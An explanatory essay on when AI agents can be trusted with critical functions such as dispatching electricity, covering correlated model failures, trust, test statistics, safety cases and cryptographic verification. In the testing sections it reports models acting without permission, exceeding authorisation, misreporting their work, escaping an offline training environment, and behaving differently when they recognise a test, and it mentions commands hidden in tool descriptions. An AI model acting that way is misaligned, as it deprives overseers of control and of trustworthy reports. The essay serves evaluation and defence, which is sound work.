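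Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which models would fail together. They took the models' answers to a separate set of open-ended questions and measured how much space a file-compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together. The program saves more space when the answers share more patterns. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared failure was 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.09 for the pairs with the least similar. Similarity in what the answers meant made almost no difference on its own. A company that wants a second opinion therefore cannot just pick a model from another supplier, or one whose answers seem different to a reader. But they tested models answering questions, and agents with their own tools and instructions may differ more.

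An AI checker is less reliable when it makes the same errors as the model it checks. When Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers, each judge overrated the models that were less accurate than itself. It marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. Some judges overrated models from their own company even more. Reid and colleagues write that language models tend to go along with answers that other agents have already given, and recommend collecting each agent's answer before showing it anyone else's.

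Adding more checkers helps less than one might expect, because they can all fail on the same problems. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. Every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could have produced a right answer. Chen's estimate of this rate from the correlations between pairs of models was only 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure of every model.

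Chen proves that the failure rates of pairs don't determine how often a whole group fails together. For example, three models could each be wrong half the time, with the first two failing independently. If the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three fail together a quarter of the time. If the third is wrong exactly when only one of the first two is wrong, the three never fail together. Every pair looks independent in both cases, so a company that compared its checkers only two at a time could not tell the cases apart.

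Adding copies of the same model helps very little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten agents running on one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent agents. The estimate uses a formula in which n agents whose errors have an average correlation of r count as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent agents. Here, r was about 0.68. The market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent's 70.2%.

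AI models from competing companies also tend to make forecasting errors on the same questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events. Part of this is unavoidable, since any forecasters who give an event a 10% chance will all be badly wrong if it happens. But a power grid that relied on these models to forecast demand would still run short if they all underestimated it.

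Shared errors can also shut a person out of a whole market. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job. Each firm picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview at any firm, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of the 20% were presumably a poor fit that any firm would have rejected. But if all the models underrate an applicant for the same reason, applying to another firm won't help.

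### Whether trust should be a goal

In her TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, Onora O'Neill says she would aim for more trust in the trustworthy but not in the untrustworthy, rather than for more trust in general. The savers who gave their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. In her view, trustworthiness comes first, and trust is other people's response to it. An objector could conclude from this that Schneier should have asked only for trustworthy AI.

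O'Neill is right that trust has no value of its own here. A power company that trusts the 99.5% agent enough to skip the check loses $4,000 a decision. But people don't always trust a trustworthy system. In the lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill gives the example of parents who wrongly thought that the MMR vaccine was more dangerous than measles, and so put their own and other people's children at risk. Improving the vaccine would not have helped, because it was already safer than the disease. A company that refuses the 99.99% agent makes the same kind of mistake and loses $900 a decision.

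O'Neill also explains that such mistakes are hard to avoid because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. A fraud that anyone can spot fails, so dishonest parties may make exactly the same promises as honest ones. In the TEDx talk, she says that people who want trust should give others evidence they can use. For example, she trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it makes itself vulnerable to her by taking them back without asking questions.

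O'Neill's view therefore corrects the argument more than it refutes it. Society needs the people who decide about a critical function to accept good AI agents and turn down bad ones, rather than to trust AI agents more in general. They can do this only if good agents exist and there is evidence to identify them.

### "Trustless" technology

Some blockchain supporters would say that good design can remove the need for trust. Xu's proposal to pay agents through smart contracts is an example. Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's unidentified inventor, described it as a system for electronic transactions "without relying on trust".

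Schneier (2019), in *There's No Good Reason to Trust Blockchain Technology*, replied that blockchains move trust from people and institutions to technology. Bitcoin cuts out some intermediaries, such as card companies, but its users still have to trust the cryptography, the software and the network. In practice, most also rely on one of a few digital wallets and one of a few exchanges. Agents that pay each other through x402 similarly depend on the facilitator that handles the payment and on the company that promises to redeem the token for dollars.

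Schneier's more serious complaint is that users have no recourse when this trust is misplaced. A bug in a smart contract can cost them everything they put in it. People can reverse payments in modern banking but not in bitcoin, which is how a scammer was able to keep $70,000 in bitcoin that belonged to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Users also have to trust the people in charge of a blockchain, who may step outside the system and change its rules when something goes badly enough wrong.

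The objection does hold for tasks whose results a machine can easily check. For other work, such as open-ended research, Tomašev and colleagues think whoever delegates it needs either an agent they can trust or expensive supervision.

Only part of the work of dispatching power can be checked in advance. A program can instantly confirm that a schedule adds up and that, on paper, it does not overload any line. It cannot confirm that the agent has forecast the evening's demand correctly until the evening comes, and by then a mistake may already have blacked out the district. A smart contract could withhold the agent's fee, but that would not restore power.

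### Trusting nothing and checking everything

Security engineers have a slogan, "never trust, always verify". The approach behind it, called zero trust, gives a laptop no special rights for being in the office. Each time the laptop requests something, the network checks who is asking and whether they have permission. If this is good practice, it seems odd to demand AI that people trust.

These checks are good practice, and a power company should use them. They establish who sent a command and whether the sender was allowed to send it, but an agent with a valid identity and full permission can still shut down the wrong generator. To catch that mistake, the company also needs to check the decision itself, with something like the example's $100 check, which misses one error in ten.

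Somebody also has to rely on the check. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, lists people whom society employs to check on others, such as auditors, examiners and the police, and asks whether each is trustworthy. If an inspector watched the police, somebody would have to watch the inspector. She concludes that every guarantee is incomplete and that people have to trust at some point, though she agrees that nobody needs to trust where there is a proof.

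Checking is still very useful because it can reduce what people have to trust. A company may be unable to understand its dispatch agent but able to understand a short program that blocks any command to overload a line. It can then trust that program to protect the lines. This is the old aim of having as few "trusted" components, in Shirey's sense, as possible. The slogan makes most sense as advice against giving anything access on the basis of an unexamined belief, which the argument for trustworthy and trusted AI doesn't require.

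More checking is not always better, though. O'Neill recalls a midwife who told her that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. Human operators who had to document every decision a dispatch agent makes could have less time to watch the grid.

### People who have no choice

Schneier himself raises the hardest objection to this argument, which assumes that people who do not trust an AI system will refuse to use it or insist on checking it. He expects that they will often have no choice, as with the local police. If so, an AI can run a critical function without being trusted or trustworthy.

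O'Neill doubts that people have as little choice as they say. People who seriously mistrust their tap water boil it or buy bottled water, and most people do neither. But she accepts that nobody can opt out of a public good.

The households in the district are mostly in that position. They did not choose the dispatch agent, and it balances supply for everyone on the same wires. A family that distrusts the agent can buy a battery or a generator if it has the money, which is also a cost of distrust, though it does not appear in the company's accounts.

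The company does have a choice, and so does any regulator that can forbid it to use the agent. They can refuse the agent or pay for a check, so the argument's step about distrust holds for them, but not for the households, who bear much of the harm from a blackout. The households' electricity use also gives no warning if the agent slowly becomes worse, because they might go on using nearly as much, whereas customers of a bad shopping assistant could leave it.

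So the argument is weak as a prediction. Companies can hand over critical functions before anyone has shown that the agents are trustworthy, and the public may have to go along with it. Schneier's requirement makes more sense as a norm. Before a company hands over a function that people cannot opt out of, it should have good evidence that the agent is trustworthy, and the people affected, or a regulator acting for them, should be able to judge that evidence and refuse the handover. The company can start the agent on small tasks and widen its authority as the evidence comes in. But the less choice people have about using the system, the less their continued use counts as evidence that the agent is trustworthy.

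## Testing how a system behaves

The most direct way to find out whether an AI agent is trustworthy is to give it work and watch what it does. Engineers can do this without understanding the billions of numbers inside the model. But they need to decide beforehand what they are testing for, because almost any result could support a claim as vague as "the agent works".

For the power company, a testable claim would specify the task, the conditions and the failure rate the company will tolerate. For example, it could claim that the agent makes fewer than one wrong decision in 1,000 when dispatching power for this district, with the present generators and in weather like the past ten years'. The company must also define a wrong decision. If it counts only blackouts, it will miss decisions that overloaded a line but happened not to cause a blackout.

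### Building tests that resemble use

The company could replay the past ten years, giving the agent the forecasts and readings that the human operators had at the time. This is cheap and safe, but the recorded grid does not react to the agent. If the agent starts a different generator at noon, the record no longer describes what the grid would be doing at one o'clock. The company needs a simulator to work that out, and any error in the simulator carries over into the test.

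Companies that build language models face the same difficulty. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write a new final reply to each. Software then labelled these replies for signs of unsafe behaviour. OpenAI warns that what people ask of its models changes over time, and that the original conditions are hard to reproduce faithfully. The method also stops after one reply, so it cannot show what the user would have done next.

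### The rule of three

Suppose the company runs n trials and the agent gets every one right. If the agent's true failure rate is q and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − q)ⁿ

The company can rule out any failure rate that would make a clean run very unlikely. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so the highest rate that the company cannot rule out is the one for which

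(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, and so

q ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 300 trials without a failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that the agent is right 99.9% of the time, the threshold for using the dispatch agent without a check, the company needs about 3,000 such trials.

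The 95% describes the reliability of the test, not the chance that this agent is good enough. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 decisions would still pass 3,000 trials without a failure about one time in 20. A developer who tested 20 such agents would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass, and could then advertise that one. The company should therefore fix the number of trials in advance and ask to see the results of every test the developer ran.

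The test is good at catching bad agents. An agent that is right 99.5% of the time would complete 3,000 trials without a mistake only about once in 3.4 million attempts. But the test also rejects some good agents, since one that is right 99.99% of the time would make at least one mistake in 3,000 trials about 26% of the time. The company can reject fewer good agents by deciding beforehand to accept a single failure, but it then has to run about 4,740 trials to reach the same bound.

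The $100 check makes mistakes less costly and testing easier. With the check, the agent has to be right only about 99.1% of the time, and about 335 trials without a mistake are enough to show that. The company would also have to test the check by giving it wrong decisions and counting how many it catches.

The method soon becomes impractical for rarer failures. Showing that an agent fails less than once in a million decisions takes three million trials without a failure. An agent that makes one decision every five minutes would need more than 28 years to complete that many, so the company would have to rely almost entirely on its simulator.

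### When the bound stops holding

The dispatch agent makes 3,000 decisions in about ten and a half days, but they are not independent trials, because two decisions made five minutes apart involve nearly the same weather and demand. If the agent's weakness is the evening peak, the company has tested it at that peak only about ten times, and ten evenings without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26% of evenings. Scenarios drawn at random from ten years of records would be much better evidence than ten consecutive days.

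The bound also applies only to the conditions that the tests covered. Suppose the company tests the agent in spring, and the agent never fails in mild weather but gets one decision in ten wrong in a heatwave. If 2% of the year's decisions are made in heatwaves, the overall failure rate is 0.2%, twice the limit, and no number of spring trials would reveal it. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of its own alignment evaluations.

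An attacker causes a more serious problem, because a failure rate is an average over the inputs that the agent happens to receive. If one message in a billion makes the agent shut down a generator, random testing will almost certainly miss it, and the average failure rate will look excellent. But someone who discovers that message can send it every time, which raises the failure rate to 100%. Companies therefore hire people to attack their systems before release. If these testers can't break in, that is useful evidence about how much effort an attack takes. The rule of three doesn't give a bound here, because it assumes random trials, and a cleverer attacker would choose inputs deliberately.

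### Capability and reliability

When people say an agent "can" do a task, they often mean that it has done it or usually does, but someone who depends on the agent needs to know how often it fails. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, show that the difference between succeeding sometimes and succeeding reliably can be large. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which METR expects it to succeed 80% of the time.

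In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to its chart with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The model's 80% horizon was three hours and six minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. A user who can accept failure half the time could therefore give the model at least two days' work, but one who can accept failure only a fifth of the time could give it about three hours' work.

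Few critical functions could tolerate either success rate. METR's method gives a rough idea of the time horizons at higher rates, because it fits the results to a logistic curve. On such a curve, shortening the task by a given factor always multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. If Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, its odds rise from even (50%) to four to one (80%) when the task becomes about 5.2 times shorter. Repeating that step gives the rest of this table.

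| Time the task takes a person | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 36 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 7 minutes | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 81 seconds | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |
| 16 seconds | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |

Only the first two rows come from measurements, and even those are uncertain. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and only 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite are eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). The two horizons are also not independent. METR (2026) explains in a note on the method's limitations that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately, so a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

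The lower rows are much less certain, since the curve may have the wrong shape for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for them. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Still, the table shows why a 16-hour horizon does not justify leaving an agent alone for two days with something important.

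A 50% success rate can mean that a system succeeds about half the time on every task, or that it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks of around that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks it always completed could delegate those with some confidence. But METR runs each task only six times, and six successes out of six rule out only failure rates above 39%, at 95% confidence.

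Agents also seem to do worse in ordinary work than on benchmarks. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them, whereas most jobs depend on earlier conversations and other people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves finished models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of the research tasks that AI can handle. The comparison is loose, since the models and the ways of judging success differ, but it gives companies good reason to test an agent on their own work before relying on a general score.

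In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. The update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

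### Writing the argument down

Test results alone do not show that an agent is safe to use. Someone also has to explain why the results apply to the job the agent will do. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation do this in a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting.

The power company's safety case would begin with its claim about the dispatch agent and break it into parts that someone can examine:

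- The agent made no wrong decision in 3,000 scenarios drawn at random from ten years of records.
- The simulator predicted the real grid's behaviour accurately when the company compared the two.
- Nobody outside the company can send the agent messages, so an attacker cannot choose its inputs.
- The agent in the control room is the one that the company tested.

Each part needs its own evidence, and the last part needs a quite different kind of evidence from a behavioural test. A critic, preferably an independent one, can then attack the weakest part of the argument. If four assumptions are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 81%. Running 30,000 trials instead of 3,000 would add evidence for only one of the four.

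Writing the argument down also shows what the company has to redo when something changes. Suppose the company wants to let the agent read email from large customers so that the agent can negotiate when they cut back. The evidence about the simulator is still valid, but outsiders would be able to write to the agent, so the company has to test how it handles hostile messages before giving it access. A new version of the model is a bigger change because it can undermine all the results.

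A newer model is not always safer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended when working on code. Even the same model can behave differently with different safeguards. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, tested several configurations of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early variant rarely refused a set of dangerous requests when the outer filters were switched off. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a corrected variant that refused them all.

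The versions with full safeguards had refused those requests all along. If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, it would have found nothing wrong, and the model would have gone on sale with one of its two layers of protection barely working. The work took less than three weeks from first access to final report.

### What testing found in 2026

The best-known success of testing in 2026 was OpenAI's decision in late September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company's own tests found that the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and did not accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within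 scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

The model had improved in that it was less likely to slack off when a task became difficult. A test of capability alone might have counted this as purely an improvement, even though an agent that persists through obstacles may also push past those its user put there on purpose. Mint reports that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

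Outside testers found a related fault in GPT-6 Astra, the shelved model's predecessor. According to Mint, the UK government's AI Security Institute found it more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. Tests are good at catching such faults when they are common. If a model oversteps its authority in 30% of runs, a tester who tries it ten times has only about a 3% chance of missing the fault. But if the fault appears once in 10,000 runs, a tester who tries the model 3,000 times has about a 74% chance of missing it.

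OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. According to the model's safety document, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performs as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it is investigating the cause. Inaccurate reporting was also one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI evidently judged the problem tolerable this time, but because it published the finding, customers who need accurate reports can reach a different conclusion.

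Testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI reached the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. On 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI got onto the public internet from an environment that was meant to be offline. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run ended about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable systems, and Bloomberg reports that it resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Anyone who tests a capable agent therefore also needs a safety case for the test before the first trial.

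### Failures between agents

Most tests examine one agent at a time, but agents in an economy deal with one another. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observe in *Distributional AGI Safety* that developers designed most safety methods for a single powerful system. They argue that knowledge of each agent alone may not be enough to predict the harm agents do together.

A company can predict some of a system's behavior from tests of its individual agents. If a job passes through five agents that are each right 99.9% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the job comes out right about 99.5% of the time.

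Testing agents one at a time cannot show what will happen when they change one another's circumstances. Suppose electricity is cheapest at two in the morning, and a household's agent moves the car's charging to that hour. In a test with one household, the agent saves money and does no harm. When 100,000 agents do the same, demand jumps at two o'clock and may overload the local lines, even though each agent behaves exactly as it did in its test. The tests missed this risk because they assumed that prices and demand would stay the same whatever the agent did.

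Groups of agents can also have abilities that none of their members has. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial analysis in which one agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the calculations, and a fourth directs the work and writes it up. Agents could divide up a dangerous task in the same way, so showing that each agent lacks a harmful skill does not show that the group lacks it.

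Testing every combination of agents is impractical. A market of 1,000 agents contains 499,500 pairs, so running 3,000 trials on each pair would require about 1.5 billion trials. Even then, the tests would miss any failure that occurs only when three or more agents interact.

How much a tester can do depends largely on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared platforms with agreed rules, and the open internet, which has no central authority. A company that runs every agent can test the whole system in a simulator. On a shared platform, competitors would have to agree to test their agents together. On the open internet, a tester does not know which agents will turn up. Reid and colleagues list the evaluation of multi-agent systems among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still need to fill.

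Developers have begun to test parts of the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model communicates with other agents when nobody intended it to. A grid company could go further and simulate a city of charging agents. This would show the surge at two o'clock before any real line overloaded, but not how those agents would react to one from a supplier that had yet to enter the market.

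## Proving which system acted and what it ran

A test result applies only to the system the testers ran. The power company's safety case therefore also needs evidence that the agent in the control room is the one that passed, and that it is working from genuine data. In computer security, both are questions of integrity, which covers data as well as code. Schneier predicts that integrity will be the key security problem of the next decade, and thinks a smart power grid and useful AI agents are impossible without it.

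He counts honest mistakes as breaches too, so a meter that drifts out of calibration is an integrity failure even if nobody has tampered with it. *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (Berkman Klein Center, 2025), which he wrote with Davi Ottenheimer, distinguishes input, processing, storage and contextual integrity. For the dispatch agent, these would mean that its readings are genuine, the right program processes them correctly, nobody changes the records afterwards, and data goes only where the people it came from would expect.

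Schneier asks whether anyone can build a system with integrity out of parts that lack it, and says the answer isn't obvious. He compares this to the question behind the internet, which was how to build a reliable network from unreliable parts. The internet does this largely by having the computers at either end detect missing packets of data and send them again, so the cables don't have to be perfect.

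A cryptographic signature lets the receiver of a message detect whether anybody has altered it, even if criminals run every computer it passed through. But the receiver needs something to check the message against, such as a key, a chip or a published list, and somebody has to supply that honestly. A system of agents can therefore contain many dishonest parts, but it still depends on a few being honest.

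### How a good test result can become worthless

Suppose the dispatch agent was right 99.99% of the time in its tests, but the supplier later replaced its model with a cheaper one that is right 99% of the time. On the earlier figures, the company would go from gaining $900 per decision to losing $9,000. This could happen without dishonesty, since the supplier may have compressed the model to save memory and assumed that nobody would notice.

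False inputs can do as much damage even when the right model is running. If someone forges the demand readings for one decision in 100, and the agent gets all of those decisions wrong, it is right only about 98.99% of the time. The company then loses about $9,100 a decision, even though the agent is as good as it was when it was tested.

*Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) lists many agent inputs that an attacker could forge, including messages, memories, retrieved documents and tool descriptions. Tool descriptions are an easy target because an agent reads them to learn what a tool does, and an attacker who edits one can hide a command in it. Reid and colleagues recommend that publishers sign their tools so that an agent can check where a tool came from before using it. A signature does not prove that the publisher was honest or careful, and signed data can still be wrong,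 such as a temperature reading from a thermometer next to a hot pipe.

### Who is selling and who is paying

Suppose the dispatch agent needs a forecast of tomorrow's demand and finds an unknown agent selling one for $40. The buyer has reason to check who the seller is and whether it is running the model whose good test results it advertises. The seller has reason to check whether the buyer is authorized to spend the power company's money.

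Agents can first identify themselves with digital signatures. Each agent has a private key, which it uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check its signatures but not to make new ones. To check a seller's identity, a buyer sends it a new random number, which the seller signs and returns. If the signature matches the seller's public key, the other party currently holds the private key. An impostor could not reuse an old reply, because the number is new.

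This assumes that the private key is still secret and that the buyer has the right public key. A signature made with a stolen key looks exactly like a genuine one. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign actors used a stolen signing key to forge the digital tokens that open government email accounts. They took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Even if the key is safe, a signature doesn't prove which software the seller ran. The seller could replace its forecasting model and keep signing with the same key.

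Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* cites a survey of more than 1,600 technical leaders in which 46% still identified their agents with shared API keys, which work like passwords for software. Anyone who copies such a key can pass as the agent. The article also says that fake agent identities got through on about 80% of the websites in one test. It is reporting on a white paper by a company that sells an alternative.

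A buyer learns little from a stranger's signature, so the seller may also present a verifiable credential. An issuer, such as a testing laboratory, checks a fact about the seller and signs a statement containing that fact and the seller's public key. The holder, here the forecasting agent, keeps the statement and shows it to customers. The verifier, here the dispatch agent, checks the issuer's signature and the expiry date, confirms that the issuer hasn't withdrawn the credential, and makes the holder prove that it has the matching private key.

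The verifier has to assume that the issuer was competent and honest. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025), which compares the protocols that agents use to deal with one another, warns that a credential can outlast the good behaviour that earned it. People may also apply a certificate from one field in another. The laboratory's credential shows that a certain model forecast well when the laboratory tested it, but not that the seller is running that model today.

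Credentials can also keep some information private. The dispatch agent could prove that it is authorised to spend at least $40 without revealing its limit, so the seller would have less opportunity to raise the price.

The buyer needs a signed chain of delegation to show that the company agreed to the purchase. Suppose a manager signs a statement that the dispatch agent, identified by its public key, may spend up to $200 on forecasts by Friday. The dispatch agent delegates the purchase to a helper agent and signs a second statement that limits the helper to $50. The seller receives both statements, checks the signatures, and confirms that neither agent passed on more authority than it had. The helper can spend up to $50, the smallest limit in the chain, so it can buy the forecast.

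The chain proves that the helper has permission to spend, but not how much the others have already spent, so somebody has to keep a running total. If the dispatch agent let ten helpers spend $50 each from a $200 budget, every chain would be valid, but together they could spend $500.

Companies have begun to build such chains into payments. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google, PayPal and others introduced in 2025, uses a signed "mandate" to record what the user authorised, such as a spending cap or the contents of a basket, and whether a person was present. The company Proof has launched a protocol in which the user's digital wallet signs the exact terms. According to its press release (PYMNTS, *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent*), the signature no longer matches if the agent changes the amount or the recipient.

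Neither system can show that the user read the terms. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, warns of "consent exhaustion". A manager who has to approve 100 purchases a day will probably stop reading them, but the signatures will still be valid.

### Which model produced the forecast

The buyer now knows who is selling but not what the seller is running. Hardware attestation is one way to find out. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner cannot easily read or alter. The chip computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. It then signs the hash, together with a fresh number from the buyer, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the laboratory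 included the tested model's hash in its credential, the buyer can compare the two hashes. If they match, the seller has loaded the model the laboratory tested.

The buyer must now trust the chip and its manufacturer. The sealed area is "trusted" in Shirey's sense, because a flaw in it would undo the guarantee. Hu and Rong mention that somebody could tamper with the chip before delivery or attack it through a side channel, meaning a leak through something like the chip's timing or power use.

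Attestation covers only what runs inside the sealed area. Many agents are fairly short programs that send the hard questions to a language model on another company's computers. Attesting the short program would prove nothing about the model, which handles most of the agent's task. The model's operator would have to provide a separate attestation.

A zero-knowledge proof does not depend on a chip. The seller first publishes a commitment C, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the numbers inside its model, called weights, without revealing them. After using the model on an input x to get a forecast y, the seller generates a proof of this statement:

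There are weights w that match C, and the model with weights w turns x into y.

The buyer checks the proof against C, x and y. It learns that the statement is true but nothing else about w, which is why the proof is called zero-knowledge. This suits a seller whose model is a trade secret.

The buyer has to assume that the cryptography is sound, that engineers correctly translated the model into the form the proof requires, and that C belongs to the model the laboratory tested. Even if these assumptions hold, a dishonest seller could run the model 100 times and give a valid proof of only the answer it liked best, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. To prevent this, the buyer can choose the seed for the random numbers after the seller has committed to its model and input.

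The main obstacle to using these proofs is the resources they require, which Hu and Rong say include the time to generate the proof and the work of designing it. They recommend such proofs only for steps where a failure would do a lot of harm. Much of the burden comes from the size of the computation. A model that uses all of its 8 billion weights performs about 16 billion additions and multiplications for each token, or piece of a word, that it produces. An answer of 500 tokens takes about eight trillion, and the proof has to account for every one.

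If generating a proof took 10,000 times as long as generating the answer, an answer that took two seconds would need about five and a half hours of proving. The buyer of tomorrow's forecast might be able to wait that long, but an agent that dispatches power every five minutes could not. If proving took only 100 times as long, the agent would wait three minutes and 20 seconds, just within its five-minute limit. A specialised forecasting model might also be much smaller than a language model, which would make its answers easier to prove.

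Running the model again is a check that takes less computation. *ERC-8004*, a draft standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, lets developers choose between customer ratings, zero-knowledge proofs, attested hardware, and having the task repeated by parties who risk a deposit, because a medical diagnosis should get stronger checks than a pizza order. If three parties repeat the forecast, the total computation is four times the original. But they need access to the model, which the seller may refuse, and the buyer has to trust that they are not working together.

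### A record that nobody can quietly change

If the district runs short of power tomorrow, the company will want to know what its agent bought and why. A tamper-evident log helps because each entry includes a fingerprint of everything before it. If e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on are the events, and H is the function that computes a hash, the fingerprint after event i is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

If someone changes an old event in the log, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. An auditor who kept a copy of the latest fingerprint will see that it no longer matches the log. Without an outside copy, the log's owner could change the event, recompute all the fingerprints, and leave no trace.

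The log can look complete when it isn't, because an event that the software never recorded leaves no gap in the chain. Hu and Rong point out that an agent may log only the actions that make it look good. The other party's records can expose some of these omissions. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes signed delivery receipts. If the buyer holds one for the forecast, the seller cannot later claim to have predicted something else.

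The NIST consultation paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their intent as well as their actions. Intent is much harder to record, because a log can preserve the reason the dispatch agent gave for choosing a seller but cannot show that this was the real reason.

### A valid purchase that goes wrong

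Suppose all these checks succeed, and the power company can prove who sold the forecast, who authorised the purchase, which model ran and what it predicted. The model predicted a mild evening, but the evening is hot and the district runs short of power. The seller ran exactly the model that the laboratory had tested, but the tests included very few hot evenings. The cryptographic checks all worked correctly, but they could not establish whether the forecast would be accurate.

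The purchase could also go wrong even if the forecast were perfect. Another seller might have offered the same forecast for $25, and the buying agent might have ignored it because the agent's maker earns a commission from the $40 seller. The chain of delegation would still be valid because the price was within the limit, and the log would still be accurate, even though the agent's choice was disloyal.

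Cryptography can prove to the company which system acted and what it ran, but not that buying the forecast was wise or that the agent was serving the company when it bought it. As Hu and Rong put it, "proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment". The company needs behavioural tests to judge the agent's decisions. To judge its loyalty, the company needs to know who controls the agent and who pays that controller.

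The proofs still make both problems easier to investigate. Because the company knows which model ran, it can test that model on hot evenings and warn other customers. If the log shows that the agent chose the more expensive seller 40 times in a row, an auditor has good reason to ask about commissions.

### Six ways for one agent to trust another

Hu and Rong sort the mechanisms in agent protocols into six models of trust. The model they call "brief" relies on a credential, and the one they call "proof" includes signatures, tamper-evident logs, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs.

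| Model | What the other party relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Credentials signed by an issuer | The issuer may be wrong, or the credential out of date |
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | Nobody has checked it |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what happened | It can be costly, and covers only what the parties chose to prove |
| Stake | A deposit that the agent loses if it misbehaves | Somebody has to detect the misconduct |
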